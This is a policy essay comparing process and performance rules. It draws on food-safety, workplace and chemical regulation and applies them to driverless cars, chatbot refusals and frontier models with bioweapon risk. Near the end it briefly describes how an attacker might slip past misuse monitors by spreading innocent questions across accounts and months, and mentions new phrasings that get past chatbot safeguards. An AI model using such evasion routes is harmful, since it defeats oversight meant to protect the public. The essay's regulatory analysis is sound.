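American food safety regulators require companies to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. After the Department of Agriculture introduced this system for meat and poultry in the late 1990s, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. These figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

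*Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used a stronger design to study a similar rule for juice. Using data from 1998 to 2008, it compared the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a group the rule didn't affect, and estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the solution was pasteurization, not planning. Both could be right, since a company that studies its hazards may decide to pasteurize. The juice rule also included a performance standard, which required processors to reduce the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining the two types of rule than for planning alone.

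California's experience with workplace safety was less encouraging. The state requires employers to have a program for preventing injuries. Researchers at RAND compared injury rates before and after inspections at workplaces the state inspected up to 2006, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* reports that injuries fell by more than 20% over two years where inspectors looked beyond the written program and found failures in training, hazard control or accident investigation. But inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited only violations of the requirement to have a written program, with an average penalty of $150.

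If the remaining inspections had no effect and all the workplaces began with similar injury rates, a 20% fall in injuries at 5% of them would reduce total injuries by only about 1%. Even the 20% may overstate the benefit, because inspectors may have looked harder at workplaces that had just had an unusually bad year.

None of these studies shows that process rules prevent catastrophes. The closest evidence comes from the chemical industry, where damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But regulators adopted the first of the two main federal rules on managing chemical accident risks only in 1992, halfway through that period. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that systematic research was lacking on which types of rule work and under what conditions.

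### Process rules still need measurement

The food inspectors' experience shows how a process rule can seem to reduce harm even when the written plans it requires are deficient. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. It found significant violations in 44 of them, 42 because of incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

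The department's tests of meat showed that Salmonella was falling, though a regulator who looked only at the paperwork would have thought the program had failed. The department also set performance standards for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the planning rule. Testing gave some indication of whether the rule worked, but it couldn't replace the rule in everyday production, because laboratories could test only a limited number of samples and companies sometimes had to ship meat before the results arrived.

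Measurement also affects how firms respond to regulation. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and reporting penalties changed factories' releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm has little reason to include a hazard in its plan if it is expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to notice it. An AI developer could likewise avoid testing for an ability that would require costly safeguards.

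Detailed rules don't solve this problem by themselves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing more specific rules over time. It assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. The plan reviews in the meat industry suggest that even judging practices takes expertise regulators may lack, although an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise.

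A regulator can test parts of a developer's process directly. For example, it could give the developer's red team a model with 20 planted faults. If the team found all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that the team finds at least 86% of faults of that kind. That result would be much better evidence than a record of 2,000 hours spent on testing, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

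### A decision procedure

A drafter should first divide a product's risks into parts, because the best type of rule may differ between them. Four steps, based partly on Coglianese and Lazer's test, can then guide the choice for each part.

1. Can testers measure the harm, or a proxy with a known link to it, precisely enough and early enough to act? If so, set a performance standard.
2. If not, is there a technique known to work for every firm? If so, require it.
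3. If not, require the firm to manage the risk, and set performance standards for the parts of its process that testers can check.
4. Can those checks show that the remaining risk is acceptable? If not, the legislature has to decide whether firms may sell the product anyway.

| | Driverless car | Chatbot asked for self-harm instructions | Frontier model that might help a biological attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
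| Can testers measure the result? | Yes, for injury crashes | Yes, for the model's replies | No |
| Main rule | Limit on injury crashes per mile | Limit on harmful replies | Managed process with tested parts |
| What the main rule misses | Dangers before the car has a record, and rare crashes | New phrasings, and what the user does next | Attacks that the process fails to foresee |

Ordinary crashes involving driverless cars are common enough to count, as Waymo's data show. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and the law allows driverless cars at most half that rate. To show with 95% confidence that its cars comply, a company could have at most four injury crashes in five million miles. The regulator could also use ordinary tests for parts such as the brakes.

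A new company has no such record, so it also needs a process rule for its road trials. In 2018, a test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her as a pedestrian or predict whether she would cross the car's path. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

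**A chatbot's refusal of a common harmful request.** Coglianese and Crum themselves suggest that a rule could require a set response, such as information about a crisis hotline, when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. With the same 1% limit and 95% confidence as in the earlier example of falsified records, testers could run 3,000 independent conversations and allow at most 20 harmful replies. They should also include harmless questions, such as a student asking about suicide prevention, to catch a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject at all.

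This standard covers what the model writes, not whether the user is safe afterward. To find out whether the required response helps, researchers would have to study what happens to users. The developer should also have to look for and report new phrasings that get past the safeguards, so that testers can update the test.

A frontier model's contribution to a biological attack is hard to measure because attacks are so rare and uplift trials are too small to detect the increases in risk that matter most. No single safeguard is known to be sufficient for every model. Regulators should therefore require developers to identify plausible routes to an attack, test the model's relevant abilities, add safeguards and watch for misuse.

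The regulator could test that monitoring with staged requests for dangerous help. If it made 300 independent requests and the monitors caught them all, it could be 95% confident that the monitors miss less than 1% of such requests. A real attacker might be harder to catch, for example if they spread innocent-looking questions over several accounts and months.

Even excellent results would not show that the yearly risk of an attack was below a few in a million. The legislature would have to decide whether to allow the model's release despite that uncertainty, restrict who can use it, or wait for better evidence. The decision is harder for a downloadable model, which the developer can't monitor or recall.
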